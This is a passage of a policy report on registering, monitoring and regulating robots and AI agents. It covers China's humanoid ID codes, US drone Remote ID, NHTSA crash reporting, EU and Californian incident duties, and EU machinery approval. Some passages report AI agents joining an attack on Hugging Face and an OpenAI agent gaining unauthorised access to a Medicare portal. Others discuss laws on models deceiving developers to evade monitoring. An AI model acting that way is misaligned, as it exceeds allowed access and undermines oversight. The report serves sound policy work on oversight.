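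The midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would expand incident reporting and override only weaker state laws. The bill may not pass, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) forecasts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. At a debate on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, called three years "a lifetime in AI" when he objected to a proposal to stop states from making their own rules for that long.

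These proposals mainly concern powerful models, and not all of them should be applied to robots. Amodei explains that a pause in 2023 made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, just as experiments on bacteria would reveal little about human psychology. Robots that can't reliably fetch a ball may be at a similar stage. If so, slowing them down now would achieve little, but recording how they improve would still be useful. Amodei's experience also suggests that regulators who start with monitoring could still be late in taking the next step. He thought that by June 2026 governments were at least a year behind, even though several had started with transparency.

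### Facts and values

Better data could settle some of these disputes, including how fast robot production is growing, how much reporting costs a small company, and whether published test results lead manufacturers to improve their products.

Whether monitoring is worth the money depends on both facts and values. Suppose that a programme costs $50 million a year, and that the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster is one in a thousand. The programme pays for itself through disaster prevention alone if

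reduction in yearly risk × $100 billion ≥ $50 million

To justify its $50 million annual cost through this risk alone, a monitoring programme would have to reduce the risk by 0.05 percentage points, or half. That is a lot to expect from a programme that only collects information, since somebody still has to act on it. If monitoring cut the risk by a tenth, it would save $10 million a year on average, and the other $40 million would have to come from preventing ordinary accidents or avoiding badly written rules.

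The size of the risk and the effect of monitoring are questions of fact, though nobody can answer them precisely, but how to weigh them depends partly on values. Someone may reasonably think that losing $100 billion at once is worse than losing $100 million a year for a thousand years, particularly if the disaster also kills people or leaves a society unable to recover. That person would pay more for monitoring than the average annual loss alone would justify. Someone else may refuse to let the government collect information about machines in private homes, even if the monitoring programme would pay for itself.

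Thierer and Toner both accept that nobody can reliably predict what a new technology will do. They disagree partly about who should bear the harm from a mistake. If governments wait, the harm falls on people the machines injure, and if governments restrict the machines too early, it falls on people who would have benefited from them, such as a disabled person who has to wait five more years for a robot that can help them out of bed. Monitoring makes both mistakes less likely, but governments can't use it to determine which is worse.

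## Registers and identity numbers for robots and AI agents

To tell whether machines are becoming more dangerous, a regulator has to know how many there are, where they are, who is responsible for them, and what software they run, including the version. The version is the easiest of these to overlook, but after an accident, regulators should first check the other robots that ran the same one.

China has gone furthest in registering humanoid robots. In May 2026, a standards committee under its industry ministry opened an online platform that gives each humanoid a 29-character identity code. By the launch, the platform had issued codes to more than 28,000 robots of over 200 models from more than 100 companies (Global Times, 2026). The United States and the European Union have no equivalent, according to The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code*. Robotaxis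 there do have chassis numbers and licence plates, like other cars.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

The maker of a humanoid robot in Wuhan, for example, gives it a code at the factory. According to Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026), the first two characters identify the country, the next four the maker, the next six the model, and the last 17 the individual robot. The code links to a longer record, which includes the robot's hardware and its level of intelligence.

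In China, a humanoid robot needs an entry in the product information system before anyone sells or uses it, according to Zhou (2026), in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*. ECNS's *Humanoid robots to get life-cycle tracing ID numbers* (2026) describes a pilot in Hubei province in which the platform also shows a robot's repairs, the kinds of work it does, and live data on joint wear, battery and accuracy. The pilot's organisers expect this to help them locate faults and determine who is liable. A second-hand buyer could also check the robot's history instead of testing it again.

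If one of the robot's arms wears out and counts as a key part, the repair firm needs authorisation to replace it. The firm must then link the code to the robot again, so that the record doesn't describe the old arm, and retest the robot. When the robot reaches the end of its life, its data must be wiped and its links to other systems removed before recycling. Nobody may refurbish and resell a scrapped robot, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026).

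Zhou describes no similar step for a software update, although an update can change a robot's behaviour far more than a new arm does. A robot keeps the same identity code for life even though its software may change every week. The Next Web reports that the record includes a robot's software training history, but that would not necessarily show which version was running at the time of an accident. VietTimes' *Trung Quốc thiết lập “căn cước số” cho robot hình người* reports Chinese standards officials' concern that responsibility is often unclear after an algorithm upgrade.

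### What is binding in China

The May scheme was probably not law, although Xinhua described it as a strict "no code, no market access" rule. Guangming Daily reported a few days later that only group standards existed so far. In China, industry associations and similar bodies issue these, and companies choose whether to adopt them. ECNS had also reported that official numbering in Hubei would begin only after national standards were released.

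The ministry has since proposed several rules that would make identity codes harder to avoid:

| Document | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifecycle management specification, May 2026 | The 29-character code and duties from factory to recycling, for humanoids | Published, but voluntary |
| Guideline for at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028 | Common definitions and coding rules for identifiers, among much else | Draft from August |
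| Interim measures on robot identification codes | One code for every robot of any type | Draft from 6 November, open for comment until 5 December |
| National standard GB/T 48541-2026 | The format of that code | Voluntary, and still a draft in November |
| Ethical design standard for humanoids | A tamper-proof identifier, privacy and emotional dependence | Proposal of 2 December to write a mandatory standard |

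The November measures may be the quickest way to create a legal duty. ITHome's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码”* (2026) points out that a voluntary standard becomes binding in practice once a regulation cites it, as this draft does. The measures also include industrial and service robots, while the May scheme covered only humanoids, which Jiang describes as bipedal robots in *China to give every humanoid robot a digital ID*. However, the November code has different parts from the May one, so makers may have to convert numbers they have only just issued.

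The December proposal is at an early stage. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports that the ministry gave the public seven days to comment on its plans to write the ethics standard and eight other mandatory standards, including ones for electrical and mechanical safety. 72news.ru, citing the Russian agency RIA Novosti, reports that the ministry has allowed 18 months for each standard. If the work takes that long, the standards will be ready around the middle of 2028.

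A voluntary scheme can still reach many robots. Unitree, one of the largest makers, has connected all its machines to the platform, Zhou reports. But the share of China's humanoids that have a code is uncertain because shipment figures conflict. Chinese makers shipped 14,400 in 2025, according to ECNS. For the first half of 2026, Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) also gives the figure of more than 40,000 for China, while The Business Times' *从叠衣服到工厂作业* (2026) gives about 19,100 for the whole world. If shipments were steady, the 28,000 robots with codes were about 59% of those shipped since the start of 2025 using the Global Times figure, and about 94% using the Business Times figure. A compulsory register could settle that disagreement.

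### Drones that broadcast their identity

In the United States, a rule called Remote ID requires most drones that need registration to continuously broadcast a radio signal with an identification number, their position, height and speed, and the location of the operator or the take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can pick up the signal. It doesn't contain the owner's name, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) keeps on a separate list that it can share with the police.

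Remote ID shows where a machine is, which an identity code alone can't do. China's code is closer to a licence plate. Guangming Daily says a passer-by could scan it with a phone to find out the maker, model and production date, but this requires walking up to the robot.

The drone rule took effect for operators in September 2023, but the FAA held off enforcement until March 2024 because add-on transmitters were scarce and it had not approved enough of the sites where people may fly without one. In June 2024, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the police forces it interviewed knew little about Remote ID. The FAA was working on a way for police to look up drone owners, but had no timeline for it.

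It is hard to measure how many operators comply, because Remote ID receivers detect only the drones that are broadcasting. Finding the others requires another method, such as radar. If radar near an airport detects 200 drone flights in a month and the receivers pick up 150 of them, compliance is about 75%. This estimate is rough, because small drones are easy to miss on radar or to mistake for birds.

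A register of robots has the same problem. Inspectors could estimate how many robots lack a code by visiting a random sample of warehouses and checking each machine they find, but private homes would be much harder to sample.

### Software agents that can be copied

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposed identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to learn where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Chan and a partly different group, developed the idea of identifiers. Its identifiers apply to an *instance* of a system, such as a single chat session, and let other parties look up information about that instance. A bank could check whether an agent has a safety certificate, and an investigator could find out whom to contact to shut it down.

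A register could list models, products or instances (running copies), and the choice matters. A developer may train one model, a hundred companies may build products on it, and each product may run thousands of copies that last a few minutes. A register with one entry for the model could not have distinguished the OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face from those that did not. A register of instances would have needed about 1,200 entries for that one test, and more whenever an agent started a helper.

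A robot has one body, which takes time and money to build and can be in only one place. It can also carry a chip with a secret key that is very hard to extract. If a software agent's key is stored among its files, anyone who copies the agent also copies its identity. The company that runs the agent can prevent this by keeping the key on a separate server. When the agent contacts a bank, for example, the bank sends a random number, the server signs it with the key, and the bank checks the signature using the agent's public key in the register. A copy running elsewhere can't produce the signature unless it can also get the server to sign.

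This works only if the company is honest and still controls its server. It doesn't stop someone from running a freely available model on their own computer without an identifier. But the agent still has to deal with other people's systems to get much done. *IDs for AI Systems* argues that the parties an agent deals with could create demand for identifiers, and that identifiers make most sense where a system could have a large impact, such as by making payments or contacting people. For physical effects, the obvious places to ask for an identifier are automated laboratories, equipment suppliers and websites where people take on paid errands. A laboratory could refuse orders from unidentified agents without having a list of every agent in the world.

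The refusal works only if the laboratory can tell that an agent placed the order. An agent that uses a person's account looks like that person, and RentAHuman's labels did not help tell the two apart. If identified agents face extra checks, people will also have a reason to leave the label off. Identifiers would therefore be more useful for tracing the mistakes of law-abiding companies than for catching someone who wants to hide.

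### What registration leaves out

Hobbyists can buy motors, download a robot model and build a machine that no manufacturer has numbered. Under the drone rule, people who build their own aircraft can either attach a transmitter or fly at an approved site. Something similar could work for robots in public places. It would be excessive for a small robot on someone's desk, so a register needs a lower limit on weight or energy. The register will then contain no information about machines below that limit.

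Owners can also replace the software in a registered robot while its identity code remains valid. A chip in the robot could detect this by calculating a fingerprint of the software each time it starts, a short number that almost certainly changes if even one character of the program does. The chip would digitally sign the fingerprint and send it to the register, which would compare it with those of the versions the maker has declared. This would show whether the software had changed, but not whether the change was dangerous. It would also miss changes to a model that runs on a distant server and sends the robot its instructions.

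Registering more detail about a robot reduces its owner's privacy. A care robot's joint wear could reveal how often it lifts its owner out of bed, and its battery record could reveal when the owner is away. Critics of Remote ID for drones objected that it broadcasts the operator's position to strangers. A federal appeals court rejected a privacy challenge to the rule in 2022, but its reasoning may not extend to home robots, because flying a drone outdoors is much more public than owning a robot at home.

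China's December proposal would require encrypted storage of biometric data and irreversible erasure of a robot's data when the robot is scrapped, according to Zhou and Zhang. These rules would help protect owners from thieves and careless recyclers, but would do less to protect them from the people who run a platform that collects live data. A regulator could reduce that risk by leaving the live data with the operator and keeping only the robot's identity, software version and responsible company in the register.

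#### Finding common suppliers

Suppose ten makers have each sold 10,000 robots, and six of them license their AI model from the same supplier. A fault in that model could affect 60,000 robots, but sorting the robots by maker would not show this. If only 45,000 of the 60,000 have installed the latest update, a fault in the update could affect only those robots. To identify the robots at risk in both cases, the regulator needs to know who supplied each robot's model and which version it runs.

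None of the 29 characters in China's code identifies a software supplier. However, Beijing Municipal Government has asked companies for this kind of information on a form for planning where to deploy robots. The form, *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表（模板）*, has spaces for the AI model, the operating system and the key parts. It covers planned projects and isn't a register, but it suggests that adding the same spaces to a register would not be very difficult.

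A robot's physical parts are easier to trace than its software. On one production line in Beijing, each robot has more than 1,000 parts and every part has its own identity number, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Welcomes Its First Pilot-Scale Test Platform for Humanoid Robots* (2026). If makers linked those numbers to the robots' codes, an inspector who found a faulty batch of motors could list every robot that contained a motor from that batch. The equivalent for software is a list of the components in each version, called a *software bill of materials*. A maker may not know every component on that list, because its supplier may use components from other suppliers.

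An attacker could also use a list of robots that use the same software to find where one break-in could do the most damage. The regulator could publish each supplier's share and keep the list of machines confidential.

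## Accident reports and operating records

A register can show an inspector which robots run the same software, but someone still has to report when one goes wrong, and that report may come late. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 72 to 101 days after the agent gained access.

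OpenAI didn't know for the first one to three months. The government found out between 10 and 40 days after the company did. A reporting deadline can shorten only this second delay, because the deadline period normally starts when the company finds out. To shorten the first delay, the company needs records of what its agents do, and someone has to examine them.

### The US order on self-driving crashes

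Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required manufacturers and operators of AI-controlled cars to report certain crashes. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the older rules required companies to report only every three months, didn't require them to say whether a car had automation, and allowed them to leave out a death unless somebody had alleged a defect.

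The order covers two kinds of technology. An *automated driving system*, such as Waymo's, does all the driving, at least under some conditions. *Level 2 driver assistance* steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver has to pay attention throughout.

Suppose that a robotaxi knocks over a cyclist. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, sets out what follows:

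1. **Definition.** A crash is a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, injury, death or damage to property. The company must report it if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand, so it can't escape the duty by having the software hand over control at the last moment. A robotaxi that makes another car swerve into a wall is also involved, even if it touches nothing.
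2. **Deadline.** The clock starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news report or a lawsuit, whether or not it has checked the facts. It has five days if the crash kills someone, sends someone to hospital, inflates an airbag or involves hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving systems, a crash after which a vehicle needs towing also counts. Their less serious crashes are due by the 15th of the next month.
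3. **Recipient.** The report goes to NHTSA through a website.
4. **Investigation.** NHTSA decides whether to ask for more information or investigate a possible defect.
5. **Publication.** NHTSA publishes the reports every month, without personal details or trade secrets.
6. **Correction.** If the company learns something important after a five-day report, it files an update by the 15th of the following month. Repairing the cars is a separate matter, which NHTSA handles through recalls.

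A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost a company up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its reports of a crash in San Francisco, and a further $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. In the crash, in October 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. That was the most important part, because a human driver might also have hit her but would probably not have driven on with a person under the car.

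#### The 2025 amendment

Until June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA extended this to five days because companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet the old deadline, while its own follow-up often didn't begin for several days. It also said that most companies contacted it immediately about noteworthy crashes. The change is reasonable for most reports, but a company that wants to hide a problem is the least likely to contact NHTSA before the deadline.

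The amendment also reduced what companies have to report. They can now leave out a crash that causes less than $1,000 of damage if another vehicle hit the automated car and nobody was hurt. They also no longer have to confirm that they had nothing to report in a given month, which makes it harder to distinguish a month without crashes from one in which a company forgot to file. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, objected that companies no longer have to report a crash because a Level 2 car needed a tow, unless the crash meets one of the other criteria. It thought the government should have strengthened the programme instead of scaling it back.

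In May 2026, NHTSA considered 14 comments on the order and left it unchanged. The order expires in April 2028, but NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) mentions a plan to make it a permanent regulation.

Reporting crashes is fairly cheap. NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports a year, including updates, from 110 companies, and estimates that each report takes two hours. The total labour cost is about $2.4 million a year, or $22,000 per company. Some commenters disputed the estimates, but even if the true cost were five times as high, it would still be small for a company that builds cars.

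### Why raw counts mislead

In NHTSA's first figures, published in June 2022, 273 of the 392 Level 2 crashes involved Teslas and 90 involved Hondas. Teslas send data to their maker automatically, whereas many other manufacturers learn of a crash only if the owner tells them, so the higher count doesn't show that Tesla's software was more dangerous. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with better data may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them. Judging companies by their crash counts therefore gives them a reason to record less data.

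Companies also don't have to report how many vehicles they have or how far the vehicles travel. Suppose that one robotaxi company reports 100 crashes in a year and another reports 20. If the first drove 50 million miles and the second drove 2 million, their rates are

100 ÷ 50 = 2 crashes per million miles

20 ÷ 2 = 10 crashes per million miles

The company with fewer crashes has five times the crash rate. Comparing crash rates could still be unfair if one company drives mostly on motorways and the other in crowded city centres.

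Comparisons over time have a similar problem. A fall in reports after June 2025 may only mean that minor crashes were no longer counted.

NHTSA rejected requests to collect mileage because it uses the reports as an early warning of defects, and never meant them to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. The reports seem to work as a warning system. NHTSA says the Level 2 reports have informed many investigations, and an investigator can recognise a dangerous pattern in five similar crashes without knowing the mileage.

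Mileage data would cost little to collect. If each of the 67 companies with automated driving systems spent two hours a month on it, the total would be 1,608 hours a year, or about $200,000 at NHTSA's estimate of labour costs. Without mileage, the public can't tell whether a change in the number of crashes comes from a change in robotaxis' safety or in how much they drive.

### What AI developers must report

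Europe has written a broader duty, but it isn't in effect yet. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to the national authorities that supervise products on the market. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
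- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider normally has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but only ten if someone has died and two if the incident involves critical infrastructure. It may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This last rule is particularly useful for robots, because even a well-meant software update could erase the evidence.

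When the European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73, the reporting duty was due to start in August 2026. The guidance explains, among other things, when a provider counts as aware of an incident and how to judge whether the AI caused it. Parliament and the member states have since postponed the high-risk rules on which the duty depends. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, these rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

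California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, concerns only developers of the largest models. They must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
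- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law limits such risks to certain dangers, such as weapons and loss of control, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

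New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses much the same definition but allows only 72 hours to report. Reports go to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

| Duty | An ordinary robot injures someone | Near miss | Unsanctioned action without injury |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NHTSA order | Only if the robot is a vehicle on a public road | No | Only if it causes a crash that damages property |
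| EU, Article 73 | Yes, if the AI is high-risk and the injury is serious | No | Only if it seriously damages property, the environment or infrastructure, or breaches fundamental rights |
| California, SB 53 | No, unless it involves a very large model and one of the events above | Generally no | Only if the model deceives its developer as described above, or causes catastrophic damage |
| New York, RAISE | As in California | Generally no | As in California |

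A government may still learn of an injury that falls outside all four. If a warehouse robot puts an American worker in hospital, the employer must tell the workplace safety regulator within 24 hours, but doesn't have to say which software the robot was running.

None of the four duties clearly covered the Medicare case. The European and New York duties had not started. California's would have applied only if the access injured someone or the agent had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes, and the report would have gone to the Californian government instead of the Australian one. If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied and the incident had qualified, OpenAI would have missed the deadline even if it had discovered the incident on 31 August. Under California's 15-day deadline, OpenAI would have been on time if it had discovered the incident on or after 26 August.

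For long-term risk, the deception clause is the most promising part of the American laws, because it requires a report before anybody is hurt. But it covers a narrow kind of behaviour, and an employee of the company that would have to file the report is the first to judge whether catastrophic risk has materially increased.

### How long a rare fault takes to measure

Suppose that a regulator wants to be 95% confident that a type of robot has a dangerous fault less than once in 100 million hours. If the true rate were exactly one in 100 million, the chance of seeing no faults in *T* million hours would be e^(−T/100). The regulator needs this chance to fall to 5%:

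e^(−T/100) = 0.05

T = 100 × ln 20 ≈ 300

The robots therefore have to work about 300 million hours without a single dangerous fault. How long this takes depends on how many there are, assuming each works eight hours a day:

| Robots in use | Time needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | About a century |
| 10,000 | About 10 years |
| 100,000 | About a year |
| 1 million | Just over five weeks |

If one fault occurs while the robots are accumulating these hours, the requirement rises to about 470 million hours. The target is reasonable, because even at one dangerous fault per 100 million hours, a million robots would have about 29 such faults a year.

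Software updates make the problem worse. If 100,000 robots receive a new version every week, each version accumulates only 5.6 million hours. A week without faults shows only that the fault rate is below about one per 1.9 million hours. The regulator can combine records from several versions only if it has other evidence that the differences between them are harmless.

Early statistics can show that a robot is unsafe. If the fault rate were one in 100,000 hours, a fleet of 1,000 would have about 29 faults in its first year. But a small fleet can't prove that a robot is safe enough to sell by the million. By the time there are enough accident figures to settle that question, the robots are already common, so a regulator who wants to act earlier has to measure something that happens more often than accidents.

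### Near misses and other precursors

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, such as a robot arm stopping just short of someone's head. A *precursor* is any measurable problem that tends to come before harm, such as a failed sensor or a late emergency stop.

If a type of robot has one dangerous fault per 100 million hours of operation, and 1,000 near misses for every dangerous fault, then 1,000 robots will have about 29 near misses a year. Inspectors could learn something from these within months. If an update halved the number of near misses, inspectors could probably tell within a year or two, whereas the change might not be visible in accident figures for decades.

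The number of minor accidents may be a poor guide to the risk of serious ones. In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every major injury in a workplace there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. Later safety researchers doubted that such a ratio holds generally, because the worst accidents often have different causes from the common ones. For example, preventing sprained ankles in a factory doesn't necessarily make an explosion less likely. A regulator should therefore select near misses by how bad they could have been. A humanoid robot that exceeds its speed limit in an empty room deserves more attention than one that brushes against a sofa.

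Near misses may also give no warning of a shared fault like the one in the F-22s, so a regulator would still need to know which robots received the same update.

NHTSA declined to collect data on near misses because of the extra work, which is a stronger objection than the one about mileage. If there were ten near misses for every crash of an automated driving system, companies would file about 54,000 more reports a year. At two hours each, these would take more than five times as long as all reports do today. But a car's computer can count hard braking and sudden swerves automatically, so companies could send the totals and write full reports only for the worst cases.

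Some dangerous events involve neither a crash nor a near miss in the usual sense. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that the head of NHTSA warned in July 2026 of a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance without hitting anything, its operator doesn't have to report it under the crash order, even if the delay harms the patient. Most of the cars that stalled in the San Francisco blackout would have been missing from the crash data for the same reason.

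California has begun to close this gap. SB 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, requires operators of self-driving cars to report more and to notify local governments during systemwide failures, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Most of its requirements start only in July 2028. NHTSA is also planning a rule on how to assess automated driving, for which it intends to identify metrics "to predict and to track safety outcomes", according to OMB, the White House budget office. A metric that predicts outcomes would have to measure some kind of precursor, so NHTSA may eventually collect the kind of information it declined in May.

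#### What aviation does

Aviation has collected reports of near misses for half a century. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

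In 1976, the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send NASA a confidential account of anything that seemed unsafe, including their own mistakes. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons. The FAA generally doesn't penalise someone who unintentionally broke a rule if they reported it within ten days, unless a crime or an accident was involved. NASA was a sensible choice to receive the reports because it can't take away a pilot's licence.

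Airlines must separately report accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, to the National Transportation Safety Board, so the voluntary system supplements compulsory reporting.

Rules that protect pilots who report their mistakes would need to be somewhat different for robots. A pilot who reports a mistake was usually at risk of dying from it, whereas someone supervising a robot from another city is in no danger. And when the software is at fault, forgiving whoever reports the problem could mean forgiving the manufacturer for a defect. A regulator could promise not to punish a warehouse worker who pressed the wrong button, or an engineer who reports a flaw, but still order the company to fix the robot.

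### Missing reports, secrets and whistleblowers

A regulator can estimate how many accidents it never hears about by comparing two lists. Suppose that companies report 80 robot injuries in a year, hospitals record 50, and 40 injuries appear on both lists. The companies reported 40 of the hospitals' 50, or 80%. If they reported the same share of all injuries, the total is

80 ÷ 0.8 = 100

The two lists together contain 90 different injuries, so about ten are on neither. The true number is probably higher, because severe injuries are more likely than minor ones to appear on both lists. This overlap makes the companies' reporting look more complete than it is. NHTSA already compares its crash reports with police reports, news coverage and complaints, so it could make a similar estimate.

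Companies can also keep some information from the public as trade secrets. NHTSA allows this for only three items on the form: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in the conditions for which its maker designed it, and the written account of what happened. NHTSA still sees all three, but they are the items an outside researcher would most want when looking for a fault that several cars share. Tesla withheld the written accounts of its robotaxis' crashes in Austin in 2025, so the public knew the crashes had occurred but not why. NHTSA can't pass such information to state governments either. A reasonable compromise would be to replace the version's name with a code, which would let researchers group crashes by version without learning anything about the software.

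Incident reports under California's SB 53 are less public. They are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only an anonymized summary each year. This confidentiality may encourage honest reporting, but a robot maker that uses the model involved in an incident might not learn of the problem until months after the state does.

A company may fail to report a danger because its managers ignore employees' warnings, so employees need another way to report it. SB 53 forbids AI developers to retaliate against certain employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It wouldn't cover a cleaner who sees a robot repeatedly fail to stop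 when its stop button is pressed, although general workplace safety law might.

### Records the machine keeps

An aircraft's flight recorder can show investigators what happened even if nobody survives. A robot needs a comparable record of the time, the software version, the instruction it received, what it did, and whether a person approved it. A software agent needs the same record, plus a list of the accounts and systems it used. The EU's Machinery Regulation has its own record-keeping requirements, but a regulator could ask for these few items from any machine.

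Storage is the main practical difficulty, because a robot with several cameras produces far more data than its owner will want to keep. The robot could continuously overwrite its video and save the last 30 seconds only when something goes wrong, such as a fall or an emergency stop. The short written log takes up little space, so the company can keep it for years. Deleting entries after 30 days would be too soon, because the record of the access to the Medicare portal would have been gone by the time OpenAI discovered that access.

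## Approval before deployment, recall and triggers for stricter rules

Accident reports and logs help regulators only once machines are in use. To act earlier, a government can require a safety check before a machine goes on sale. If the check misses a danger, the government can order a recall or tell the company to stop its machines remotely. It can also decide in advance when stricter rules will begin.

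### How the European Union approves a machine

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. "Approval" is a generous word for what most machines go through, because no official sees them before they go on sale. The manufacturer assesses the risks, designs the machine to meet the regulation's safety requirements, compiles a technical file and attaches the CE mark. Whether anyone else checks this work depends on the type of machine:

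| Type of machine | Who checks it |
| --- | --- |
| Anything not on the regulation's list | The manufacturer |
| Part B of the list, such as portable chainsaws and hand-fed planing machines | The manufacturer, if it follows EU-recognised standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise an outside body |
| Part A of the list, such as vehicle lifts and certain learning safety systems | Always an outside body |

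The outside body is a testing organisation authorised by a national government and paid by the manufacturer. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, six categories always need such a check. Two of them involve machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machines with such a safety system built in. In the second case, the outside body examines only the safety system.

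The regulation defines a safety function as one that reduces a risk and could increase that risk if it fails. A camera system that has learned to recognise people and stop a robot arm performs a safety function. A vision-language-action model that decides how the arm picks up a cup probably doesn't, even though the camera system is there because the model makes mistakes. If a humanoid uses such a model to move and conventional software to keep it within limits, it is probably not on the list. Its manufacturer could then assess it alone, and it would get no more scrutiny than a portable chainsaw.

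This arrangement makes sense where conventional software can contain every serious mistake, but less so for a robot that helps someone out of bed.

The regulation's definitions don't explain "self-evolving" either. In *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, the testing company Intertek reads the term broadly, so that even a model that stops learning before sale may count if its training lets it respond flexibly to new situations. A narrower reading would cover only systems that keep learning after sale, and so would exclude many robot models. Intertek sells assessments, so it has a financial interest in the broad reading. The European Commission is writing a guide to the regulation, but the consultancy IBF Solutions notes that the published chapters are drafts and may still change.

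#### Logs and limits

The regulation requires two kinds of log. One records interventions in the machine and each version of its safety software uploaded after sale, and must cover the five years after the upload. The other records how the safety software makes decisions in autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour, and its data must remain available for one year.

Both logs exist "exclusively" to show a national authority, at its reasoned request, that the machine meets the requirements, so a regulator couldn't routinely collect them to compare fault rates across manufacturers. A machine must also be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely, which lets an inspector check which version was running without relying on a register. But a manufacturer might argue that this software doesn't include the AI model that selects the machine's movements.

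Autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond their "defined task and movement space". That limit is clear for an arm that welds car doors, but the manufacturer of a humanoid that takes orders in plain language might define its task as "housework", which rules out very little.

The regulation excludes most road vehicles. It also excludes machines specially designed for the military or police, so it would not help prevent the use of armed or policing robots in a coup.

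#### The AI Act after the Omnibus

The EU's AI Act would have added its own requirements for machines with high-risk AI. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery out of the part of the act where these requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements for robots and other machinery will include risk management, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

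From January 2027, new machines could be on sale for 18 months before the additional AI requirements apply. KAN, a German organisation that works on occupational safety standards, describes the change in *Digital Omnibus on AI* as a late amendment that remained contentious for a long time. In *AI Omnibus deal*, the digital rights group EDRi urged lawmakers to reject the whole package as a rollback of safeguards.

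The main benefit is that a manufacturer should need one assessment instead of two, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, adds that the real effect depends on what the Commission writes. Combining the assessments seems sensible because a robot's AI and motors both contribute when it injures someone. However, the new requirements could be late or weak.

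### Why an emergency stop is not enough for a humanoid

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must keep balancing and could become unstable without power. It covers robots on two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. ISO approved the project in May 2025 with a 36-month schedule, so publication is due around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, called this schedule fast for a standard. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. By June 2026, the text had reached the committee draft stage.

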